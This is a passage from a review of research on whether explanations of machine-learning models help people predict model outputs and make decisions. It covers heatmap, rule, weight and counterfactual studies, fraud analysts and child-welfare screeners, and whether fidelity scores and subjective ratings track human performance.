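In Arora and colleagues' experiment, participants first guessed the model's output for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident in that output, without changing what the review said about the stay. The screen showed the effect of each edit as they worked. Some groups saw explanations on the 20 practice reviews, but nobody saw any on the ten test reviews. The researchers put one test review after every two practice reviews because some of Hase and Bansal's participants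 had found it hard to remember, by the time they were tested, what they had learned.

The table gives results for a model based on BERT, an early language model. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that measures how sensitive the output is to each word. The last two rows use a simple linear model that the researchers trained to imitate BERT.

| Explanation during practice | Outputs predicted correctly | Test reviews with output changed | Average fall in confidence at test |
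|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same weights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's predictions. But people who had seen the list of 20 words typical of each class changed the model's output for 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people with no explanation, a benefit that a test of prediction alone would not have measured.

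Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn which words count for or against an output without learning how the model combines them. The list also suits editing well, since someone can insert a word associated with genuine reviews without working out how the model would classify the original text. Even the group without explanations had plenty of information about the model. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review and saw the result each time, so they observed the model's output for about 225 different texts. Explanations might help more when people can't experiment like this.

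People did pay attention to the words that LIME highlighted. During practice, the 20% of words that it highlighted most strongly received 39% of deletions and 49% of substitutions. But these edits lowered the model's confidence less than edits to the words that the other methods highlighted, so the problem seems to have been LIME's choice of words.

For a second model, which was linear, the explanation was the model's weights. During the test, people who had seen the weights lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 points for people who hadn't. Arora and colleagues call the difference significant, but the confidence interval in their regression runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, so the evidence is weaker than for the word list.

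### Rules or weights

Researchers have long disagreed about whether people understand rules or weights better. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work through models by hand. For a decision tree, participants followed a diagram from one condition to the next. For a logistic regression, they multiplied each input by its weight and added the results. For a small neural network, they repeated this kind of calculation for every unit. Participants then said what the model would output if one input changed slightly. They could still see their earlier calculations but had no blank form for new ones.

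Slack and colleagues count a model as interpretable only if people can do both tasks. Their results fit the common view that trees and logistic regressions are easier to follow than neural networks. People took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations in a model increased. Lage and colleagues had found no significant effect of complexity on accuracy in their alien experiments, perhaps because it is easier to correct a mistake by rereading a rule than by repeating a long sum.

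In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used explanations that only approximate a model. They trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they are edible, and explained each network with either the rules of a decision tree or a set of weights. They chose cases on which both kinds of explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so fidelity was equal on those cases. Each of the 340 participants saw rules, weights or a mixture, and predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory.

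On the mushroom data, people with the rules in view got 78.7% right, and people with the weights in view got 65.6%. On the wine data, people working from memory did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the mushroom data have more complicated patterns, which weights describe less well, and because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. The explanations were equally faithful but not equally usable, and neither kind was always better.

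Hiding the rules lowered accuracy by 14.8 points for mushrooms and 10.9 for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Interviews with 24 students, held before the main experiment, suggest why. Using a tree from memory requires recalling a chain of features and thresholds, and one student compared a value with 0.56 when the tree's threshold was 0.72. Students using weights often needed to remember only which features counted for or against an output.

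Everyone had already studied an explanation before the trials from memory, so those trials can't serve as a no-explanation baseline. Participants also learned the network's actual output after each prediction, and no group had only this feedback to learn from. The experiment can therefore compare rules with weights but can't measure how much either one improved people's predictions.

The second half of the experiment used the older form of counterfactual test, in which participants tried to change the network's output by altering one feature as little as possible. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. On the mushroom data, the difference was not significant, even though participants had predicted those outputs better with rules.

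The low success rate with rules for wine probably comes from the difference between the tree and the network. People with rules tended to make small changes, perhaps just enough to cross one of the tree's exact thresholds. That changes the tree's output, but the network's output may change at a different point. In the researchers' computer simulation of participants, larger changes succeeded more often. An explanation can therefore match a model on 90% of test cases and still be a poor guide to where the model's output changes.

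The bank's applicant could have the same problem if she paid off just enough loans to satisfy a rule that only approximates the model. To find out whether its explanations help people get approved, the bank would have to ask applicants which changes they would make and run those changes through the model.

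## Whether computed scores predict how well people do

If an explanation's fidelity score predicted its usability, nobody would need to measure usability separately. The bank could compute the fidelity of ten versions of its refusal note in an afternoon, send out the highest-scoring one and expect applicants to answer more questions correctly. Even a rough prediction would let the bank screen out the worst versions first, as Lago and colleagues recommend. Fidelity can't predict usability perfectly, since Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that rules and weights with equal fidelity were not equally usable. But it might still account for much of the difference in usability between explanations.

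### Six kinds of heatmap and three tasks

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested which heatmaps help people predict an image classifier's outputs. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers and based their results on the 723 who passed screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. One group saw no heatmaps. Six groups studied with heatmaps, each from a different attribution method. The last group saw placebo heatmaps, which highlighted whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier.

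Each person worked on one of three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and the heatmaps might reveal this bias.
- **Leaves.** The classifier separated two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, and the heatmaps might reveal how.
- **Foxes.** The classifier often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and the heatmaps might show why.

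Colin and colleagues measured the benefit as a ratio:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them

On the huskies and wolves, people who had studied with Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 82.5% over the three rounds, and people who had studied without heatmaps averaged 61.6%. The utility is the ratio of these averages, 82.5 ÷ 61.6 = 1.34, and a utility of 1 would mean that the heatmaps made no difference. On the leaves, the group without heatmaps averaged 75.2%, so even heatmaps that led people to predict perfectly would have had a utility of only 1.33.

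The researchers hid the heatmaps during the tests to avoid giving away the answers, but people could look back at the five examples from that round, so they relied less on memory.

Bold figures in the table are significantly better than no explanation.

| Heatmaps seen while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
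| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Some heatmaps helped on the first two tasks, but none helped on the foxes. The ranking of methods also changed between tasks. Saliency, which marks the individual pixels that most affect the output, tied for last on the huskies and for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its fine, speckled maps suit a classifier that relies on leaf veins and edges, but not one that relies on a whole background. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, showed the opposite pattern.

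### What the deletion scores missed

Colin and colleagues then compared each method's utility with its score on the deletion test, which measures how fast the classifier's support for its output falls as the highlighted pixels are removed. The deletion scores did not predict which methods helped. Some of the least useful methods on the huskies and the leaves had some of the best scores, and the overall relationship was weak and possibly negative. The scores also did not predict that heatmaps would fail on the foxes. Two other fidelity measures, insertion and a form of faithfulness correlation, predicted utility no better.

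This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because the comparison is between methods and there were only six. With six methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link within one task could easily have gone unnoticed. The deletion test may also measure fidelity badly. Picard and colleagues found that its ranking of methods can change depending on what replaces the deleted pixels.

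Deletion scores also ignore most of what people see in a heatmap. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the pixels, so a heatmap's appearance can change a great deal without affecting its score. A designer could turn a map with one bright spot into one that glows almost everywhere and get the same score, as long as the ranking stayed the same.

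Colin and colleagues looked for better predictors, starting with each heatmap's complexity, which they estimated from how well it compresses as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful on only one of the two image sets, the huskies or the leaves. Heatmaps also helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, as measured by a program that approximates human judgements of similarity. This similarity predicted usefulness better than complexity did. A heatmap can show that the classifier uses a fox's ears, but not which shape of ear leads to "kit fox".

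That seems a plausible reason for the failure on the foxes, and Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. But a simple cut-off doesn't fit their result for integrated gradients, which helped people on the leaves even though its similarity score there, 0.411, was higher than any method's score on the foxes.

### Other comparisons of existing explanations

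In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues compared three heatmap methods in a study with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 image classes, participants looked at three heatmaps and estimated what percentage of images in that class the classifier gets right. They also predicted which of six further images it would get right.

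| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is more stable) | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| Average error in people's estimates | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |

Guided backpropagation, which traces fine outlines, scored best on four of the seven computed measures, but people made the most accurate estimates with Grad-CAM. Of the two best-known fidelity tests, insertion and deletion, only insertion ranked Grad-CAM first. Choosing among the three methods at random would give the right one a third of the time.

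Kares and colleagues also tested whether people did better on the classes whose heatmaps had better scores. Comparing maps made by the same method removes most differences in style. They ran 21 tests, one for each combination of score and method, and found 12 significant relationships. In seven of the 12, better scores went with worse estimates. Among the nine tests of fidelity scores, better scores went with better estimates in two and worse estimates in two, and the other five showed no significant relationship.

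These p-values probably overstate the evidence. The analysis accounted for differences between people but not between classes, of which there were only 12. If people badly misjudge the classifier's accuracy on one class whatever the heatmap looks like, that class alone can make almost any score appear related to how well people do.

In Biessmann and Refiano (2021), *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, 62 people tried to tell happy faces from angry ones while seeing only the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest. They did consistently best with guided backpropagation and worst with the simplest method. The classifier's accuracy on the same partly hidden faces gave no clear ranking of the methods, and the simplest method sometimes came first. But people were naming the expression, not predicting the classifier's output, so a heatmap that uncovered the mouth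 would have helped them even if the classifier had not used the mouth.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a classifier had labelled images correctly. They correlated the participants' accuracy with three computed scores for the heatmaps the participants saw. For Grad-CAM on general images, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, so each score accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For a second method, and for both methods on pictures of dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

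The three scores measure how well a heatmap overlaps a box that people have drawn around the object. This is what Lago and colleagues call plausibility, so these correlations are weak evidence about fidelity. Nguyen and colleagues also made a more relevant comparison, in which some participants saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. On the general images, these participants were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people who saw Grad-CAM and 72.4% for people who saw only the label and the classifier's confidence. People did no measurably better with heatmaps that reflected the classifier than with heatmaps that didn't, perhaps because they could recognise most of the objects for themselves.

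### Scores that become targets

A leaderboard can make a computed score less informative over time. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied a public ranking of systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and pick out the sentences that support each answer. The ranking uses a score that combines how well the answer and the chosen sentences match those that people marked as correct. They had 75 crowd workers judge ten of these systems and five artificial ones, with five workers per system.

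Most of the Kendall correlations the researchers found between computed scores and people's responses were below 0.5. A Kendall correlation of 0.5 means that the score and the people put about three-quarters of all pairs of systems in the same order. When the researchers looked at the systems submitted in successive 12-month periods, the ranking score's correlations with people's ratings fell from moderately positive to low or negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming for it.

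The decline is suggestive, but the study covered only ten real systems, so each 12-month period can have included only a few. The study also recorded mostly opinions, such as whether an explanation seemed helpful. It measured performance only by how long people took, so it can't show whether the ranking predicts how many questions people get right. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that computed scores for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change to get a different result, were only weakly related to people's ratings, and that combining several scores didn't reliably improve the predictions.

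At least one computed score predicts human performance. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces a score for how easily people can understand a single unit, or artificial neuron, in an image model. The score correlates well with earlier measurements on people, including those in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which tested whether people could predict what a unit responds to by choosing between two options. A workshop version of the 2024 paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that a new experiment with people confirmed the score's predictions.

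Unlike the scores that failed, the one Zimmermann and colleagues designed was meant to estimate how well people would do on one specific task, and they checked it against people doing that task. A deletion score estimates how well a heatmap matches a model, and researchers have hoped that it would also predict how well people do. Even the more successful score would need new checks if designers began building models to do well on it.

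### Explanations with a known amount of error

In all these comparisons, nobody knew the explanations' true fidelity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, made their own explanations so they could set the fidelity exactly. They showed 200 people wavy lines, each made of 200 points, and asked whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. Every line contained an inserted shape 30 points wide, a peak in class A and a valley in class B. The rest of the line rose and fell at random by similar amounts, so the inserted shape was hard to find without help.

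A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that the AI supposedly used. No AI was involved, since the inserted shape determined the answer. For one group, the highlight covered the shape exactly. For the other three, the researchers moved the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the shape. The heatmaps looked equally convincing in all four groups.

Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the right answer after each, and then classified 20 more without feedback. Unlike Colin and colleagues, Baer and colleagues left the heatmaps visible during the test. This did not reveal the answers, because the position of the highlight gave no clue to the class, so participants still had to look at the line and know what to look for.

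| Overlap with the true shape | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

People did 14.6 points worse at 70% fidelity than at 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.0 to 22.2 points. They were randomly assigned to groups that differed only in where the highlight fell, so the loss of fidelity must have caused most of this difference. Earlier experiments had compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, but had not tested the levels in between.

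At 100% fidelity, scores were split in a way the average doesn't show. Of the 51 participants, 23 got at least 80% right, while many others stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 75% right. Guessing on 20 questions gives a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so scores in those two groups were only a little more spread out than if everyone had guessed. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to do the task.

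### A threshold or a floor

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as showing a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors in the explanation made no meaningful difference to people's performance. When correctness fell from 70% to 55%, performance fell by only 1.9 points. They could rule out a fall of 10 points or more, a margin they had chosen in advance.

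But accuracy at 70% overlap was already only 4.4 points above guessing. If the worse heatmaps had lowered it by another 10 points, people would have done worse than chance, so the study was likely to rule out a fall that large whether or not there is a threshold. The results fit a steady decline equally well. A straight line through the average accuracies at 100% and 70% overlap gives 61.7% at 85%, compared with the actual 62.5%, and reaches 50% at about 61% overlap. Accuracy would not be expected to fall any further at lower overlaps, because it would already be at chance. An easier task, on which people still did well at 70% overlap, would better test whether accuracy levels off.

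The step from 100% to 85% matters most for choosing between good methods, but the study's result for it was inconclusive. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but scores varied widely in both groups, so the confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 14.8. Small errors might therefore be harmless, or they might do about as much damage as the larger ones.

It is also unclear why people did worse with the shifted highlights. At 55%, the highlight had moved by 13.5 of the shape's 30 points, so it still covered the middle. Someone who already knew to look for a peak or a valley might still have managed the task, which suggests that people had trouble discovering the rule during practice. But the six people who named the rule at the two lowest levels scored no higher than 75%, so applying it may have been difficult too. Researchers could separate the two problems by letting people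 practise with accurate highlights and then testing them with shifted ones.

### Why so few people could name the pattern

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern they thought the AI used. Even among the 51 given fully correct heatmaps, only 14 mentioned peaks or valleys. Another 31 named something else, such as the overall trend of the line or the position of the highlight, and six named no pattern.

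Part of the reason is that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. Colin and colleagues blame the same limitation for the failure on the foxes. A participant who saw the correct stretch highlighted on every line still had to notice that some stretches contained a peak and others a valley, and connect this with the feedback. Across the four groups, 23 people seem never to have looked beyond the colours, since they described only the highlighted areas and not the line underneath.

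Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the answers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the nine may have understood the rule, because a shape in an unlabelled line is hard to describe and the researchers had to judge short answers. They may also have learned to link the look of the highlighted part with a class without seeing it as a peak or a valley. The difference would matter to the bank if a loan officer had to explain the model's decisions to somebody else.

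### The missing evidence on stability

Researchers have hardly tested whether stability predicts human performance. Colin and colleagues compared utility with fidelity, complexity and similarity, but not with stability. Baer and colleagues suggest that future studies vary stability the way they varied correctness. Only Kares and colleagues' experiment relates a stability score to how well people did. With Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates for classes whose heatmaps were less stable, the reverse of what the researchers expected. With guided backpropagation, stability made no significant difference.

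Kares and colleagues suggest that a more sensitive heatmap may help people judge how it responds to small changes. This seems unlikely, because their participants saw heatmaps only for the original images, not the altered copies. The relationship more likely comes from something else about the 12 classes. Comparing the three methods doesn't explain it either, since Grad-CAM and LIME were almost equally stable but people did best with one and worst with the other.

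A fair test would let people experience the instability. The bank could show participants the notes for two nearly identical applicants, one after the other, and ask what the model would do with a third. Some participants would see notes that agree, and others would see notes that conflict. The model's outputs and the average fidelity of the notes would be the same for both groups. Subhash and colleagues say stability matters because people carry an explanation over to similar cases. If that is right, participants who see conflicting notes should make more mistakes.

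### What each design can show

In one kind of experiment, computed fidelity failed to predict which heatmaps helped people, but in the other, changing the fidelity of a heatmap had a large effect. These results can both be right, because established methods may differ too little in fidelity for the differences to show up in people's answers, or deletion and insertion may measure those differences badly. Selbæk and Hammer's tests on damaged explanations make the second possibility hard to dismiss, because at least one popular fidelity measure usually gave the damaged copy a better score.

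Comparing existing methods uses real explanations of real models, but methods that differ in fidelity usually differ in appearance too. Kares and colleagues showed Grad-CAM's colours on top of the original photograph, LIME's regions over a faint copy of it, and guided backpropagation's outlines with no photograph behind them. These are the usual ways to present each method, and they placed the original image above every heatmap to reduce the difference. Even so, people may have done better with Grad-CAM because they didn't have to match the heatmap to a separate picture. If Grad-CAM had also had the best fidelity scores, the experiment would have seemed to show that fidelity predicts usability, even though the way the heatmaps were displayed could have explained the result.

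Baer and colleagues' design removes that doubt but raises others. Every error in their heatmaps was a single highlight in slightly the wrong place, while a real method might scatter its errors across the whole input or repeatedly highlight the same irrelevant feature. Their rule depended on one shape, and most models are more complicated. They also had no group without heatmaps, so they couldn't tell whether a poor heatmap was merely useless or drew people away from an answer they would otherwise have found. An overlap of 85% doesn't correspond to any particular deletion score, so nobody can use an existing method's deletion score to place it on their scale.

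Researchers could combine the strengths of both designs by damaging real explanations by known amounts while keeping their appearance the same. The bank could take notes from its current method and replace one of the named reasons with a wrong one in 10%, 20% or 30% of them, without changing the length or the rest of the wording. It would then compute fidelity scores for each set of notes and ask recruited participants, instead of real applicants, to predict the model's decisions. If the scores and people's accuracy fell together, the bank would have some reason to use the scores for choosing between notes of that kind. If only people's accuracy fell, the scores would have failed to detect damage that affects people's predictions.

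## Ratings, simplified tasks and real work

Testing what people can do with an explanation takes effort, so researchers often use one of two easier methods. The first is to ask people what they think of the explanation. For example, the bank could have applicants rate its note for clarity from 1 to 7, which takes seconds and requires no correct answers. The second is to use a proxy task, in which people usually predict the model's output.

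### Ratings and correct answers

Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". In the counterfactual test, the students also used the explanations they rated to make predictions, and the researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval). On the income data, the range was −2.6 to 5.3.

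Those ranges don't rule out a useful relationship. If each step on the scale added 5 points, people would be about 30 points more accurate with an explanation they rated 7 than with one they rated 1. But the average ratings were also a poor guide to which explanations helped. The composite was among the best-rated explanations on both datasets but produced no clear gain. Prototypes produced the only clear gain in the counterfactual test, although they had the lowest average rating on the income data.

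In the experiment with wavy lines and shifted highlights, Baer and colleagues also asked people how much they agreed with five statements about the explanations. Agreement correlated only weakly with accuracy, with no statement's correlation above 0.24 when averaged over the four groups. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 in the group where the highlight covered the shape exactly, and most were close to zero in the other groups.

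The two groups with the worst highlights are weak evidence because nearly everyone in them was guessing, and a rating can't track differences that are mostly luck. The group with 85% overlap is better evidence because its scores varied much more than guessing would produce. Most of the ratings in that group still had almost no relation to accuracy, but with 51 people, a true correlation of 0.25 could easily have come out as zero.

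People in this experiment also overestimated what they had learned. With accurate highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap, although accuracy in the last two groups was close to chance. A designer who chose among these heatmaps by average rating would have picked the right one, but would also have believed that the worst one worked for more than a third of its users.

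*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study in which participants did a simplified version of matching submitted papers to peer reviewers, with help from a model. Most of those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. GPT-4's explanations likewise raised volunteers' confidence much more than their accuracy.

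Lage and colleagues' alien experiments seem to show the opposite, because ratings mostly followed response time. However, the crowd workers' pay gave them a reason to dislike slow questions. The results are compatible if people can feel how long a question takes but can't tell, without feedback, whether they got it right, in which case ratings would be a better guide to effort than to accuracy.

### The same explanations in two tasks

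Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both simplified tasks and subjective ratings in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. One experiment used a proxy task and another used the actual decision task, with the same 24 photographs of meals in both. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong about six of them.

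They compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar, and people had to work out what the meals had in common. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, so people might spot an error if the list included "bacon" for a meal with no bacon. Everyone who received explanations saw each kind for 12 meals.

In the first experiment, 183 crowd workers predicted the AI's answer. They could see the meal's true fat content, so they didn't need to know much about nutrition. In the second, 102 crowd workers judged the fat content for themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help.

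| | Predicting the AI: similar meals | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Judging the meal: similar meals | Judging the meal: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's decision preferred the similar meals, while those who made the decision themselves preferred the ingredients. In the second experiment, people were also better at overruling a wrong recommendation when given the explanations they liked and trusted less. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

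The evidence about accuracy is less striking than the evidence about preferences. The two kinds of explanation tied at 64% overall on the proxy task. They didn't differ significantly overall on the real decision either, and a gap appeared only on meals that the AI got wrong. The proxy task didn't reveal that gap, but it didn't favour the wrong explanation. When the AI was right, people scored 78% with similar meals and 81% with ingredients, a difference that could be chance. Taken at face value, the averages imply that people would score higher with ingredient lists if the AI was wrong less than about one time in six.

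People scored 46% with no AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Buçinca and colleagues report that the gain from adding explanations was significant (p = 0.02), but they analyzed each person's 24 answers as if they came from 24 different people, and the group without explanations had only 19 people. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 75%. The first experiment had no group without explanations, so the two experiments together can't show whether an explanation that improves predictions also improves decisions.

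Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because the tasks demand different amounts of attention. Predicting the AI's decision requires studying the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can just glance at the recommendation. Participants in the first experiment found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding, which may be why they preferred the photographs.

A smaller study gave this idea some support. Eleven people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had on the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made them pay more attention to the explanations. But most of these participants were graduate students, so they may have had different preferences from the crowd workers.

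### Fraud analysts

Judging a photograph of a meal is a real decision, but the judgments had no consequences. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts who review purchases for an online retailer. The retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score, and the system automatically approves low-risk purchases, rejects high-risk ones and sends the uncertain ones to analysts. The experiment used 1,300 past purchases from this uncertain range, and the researchers knew which were fraudulent.

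The analysts worked first with the purchase data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation added too. Each explanation came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for models built from decision trees) and named the six features that contributed most to the score.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts but new purchases. To make it more like the analysts' job, they lowered the share of fraudulent purchases from half to the true rate of about 15% and let analysts escalate doubtful purchases to a senior colleague. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

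Their biggest change was to measure money:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue from perfect decisions

They estimated that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the value of the purchase. Blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times the value, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth three times as much. Missing a fraud is nearly four times as costly as blocking an honest purchase of the same value. They counted every escalated purchase as correctly decided but added ten minutes to the time for each.

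| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
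| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but much less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the recovery was not statistically significant. In the second, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Adding explanations then slowed them down, significantly for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. It did not improve their decisions, and real explanations did no better than random ones.

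The same people doing the same job thus produced opposite results on whether the score helps accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute this partly to the fraud rate, since analysts used to seeing little fraud may approve too many purchases when half are fraudulent.

Accuracy is also misleading at the true fraud rate. Someone who approved every purchase would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but would catch no fraud. In the second experiment, the LIME condition had the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue.

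The analysts' confidence didn't reflect any of this. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. Yet they escalated about as many purchases with LIME as without it, which suggests that they were no more willing to act on their own judgement. They also rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower in quality than the real ones, but their performance did not differ measurably between the two.

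In the first experiment, the analysts gave better ratings to the explanation methods that let them decide faster. They rated LIME lowest and were slowest with it. They rated TreeInterpreter highest and were fastest with it, but their decisions were also the least accurate of the three. We would expect this pattern if ratings mainly reflect effort.

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations help, but their experiment was too small to rule out an effect in either direction. Each condition had 500 purchases, of which about 75 would have been fraudulent. The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with a real explanation. That difference of seven or eight frauds per condition could be due to chance, or the explanations could have made the analysts seriously worse at catching fraud.

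The times also need careful interpretation, because much of the score's apparent effect on speed comes from the ten minutes added for each escalated purchase. Analysts escalated 5.9% of purchases without the score and 2.2% with it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The retailer had only three analysts, so the researchers couldn't put different people in different groups. All three saw the conditions in the same order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations as the study went on.

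### Child-welfare screeners and clinicians

The fraud researchers knew which purchases were fraudulent, but for many professional decisions the correct answer is harder to establish. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with social workers in Colorado who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A model gives each case a score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Teams usually spend five to ten minutes on a case.

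Zytek and colleagues designed several displays to accompany the score and tested them with 13 screeners, who completed 73 case analyses. To protect families, they changed the names in real descriptions of past reports and paired the descriptions with synthetic data about each child. The cases therefore had no real outcomes. The study recorded what the screeners found helpful and how far they trusted the model, but not whether they made better decisions.

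The screeners called a chart of the factors that raised or lowered the score helpful in 92% of analyses, and 12 people with no screening experience called it helpful in 91%. But the inexperienced group reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the screeners. A test of only the inexperienced group would have accurately estimated how often screeners find the chart helpful but greatly overestimated how often they report relying heavily on the model.

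The screeners' trust is also hard to interpret. They most often said they trusted a score because it agreed with their own judgement, so a high trust rating may reflect only that agreement.

Working with professionals was most valuable for finding problems that the researchers might not have thought to test. One participant couldn't believe that missing birth dates for two parents lowered a child's risk, as the chart indicated. The chart may have been faithful to the model, which used 461 facts about each case, some with no obvious meaning for a social worker. Screeners also objected to a display of similar past cases because their training, which crowd workers would not have had, discourages them from deciding one family's case by its resemblance to another's.

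In medicine, the results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. A count like this gives a study of eight doctors the same weight as one of 800, and small studies often miss real effects.

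Some clinical studies also don't test whether explanations add anything to a model's predictions. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an experiment in which five anaesthesiologists judged the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall during surgery, either unaided or with a model's predictions and explanations. The predictions and explanations together helped, but the experiment didn't test the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

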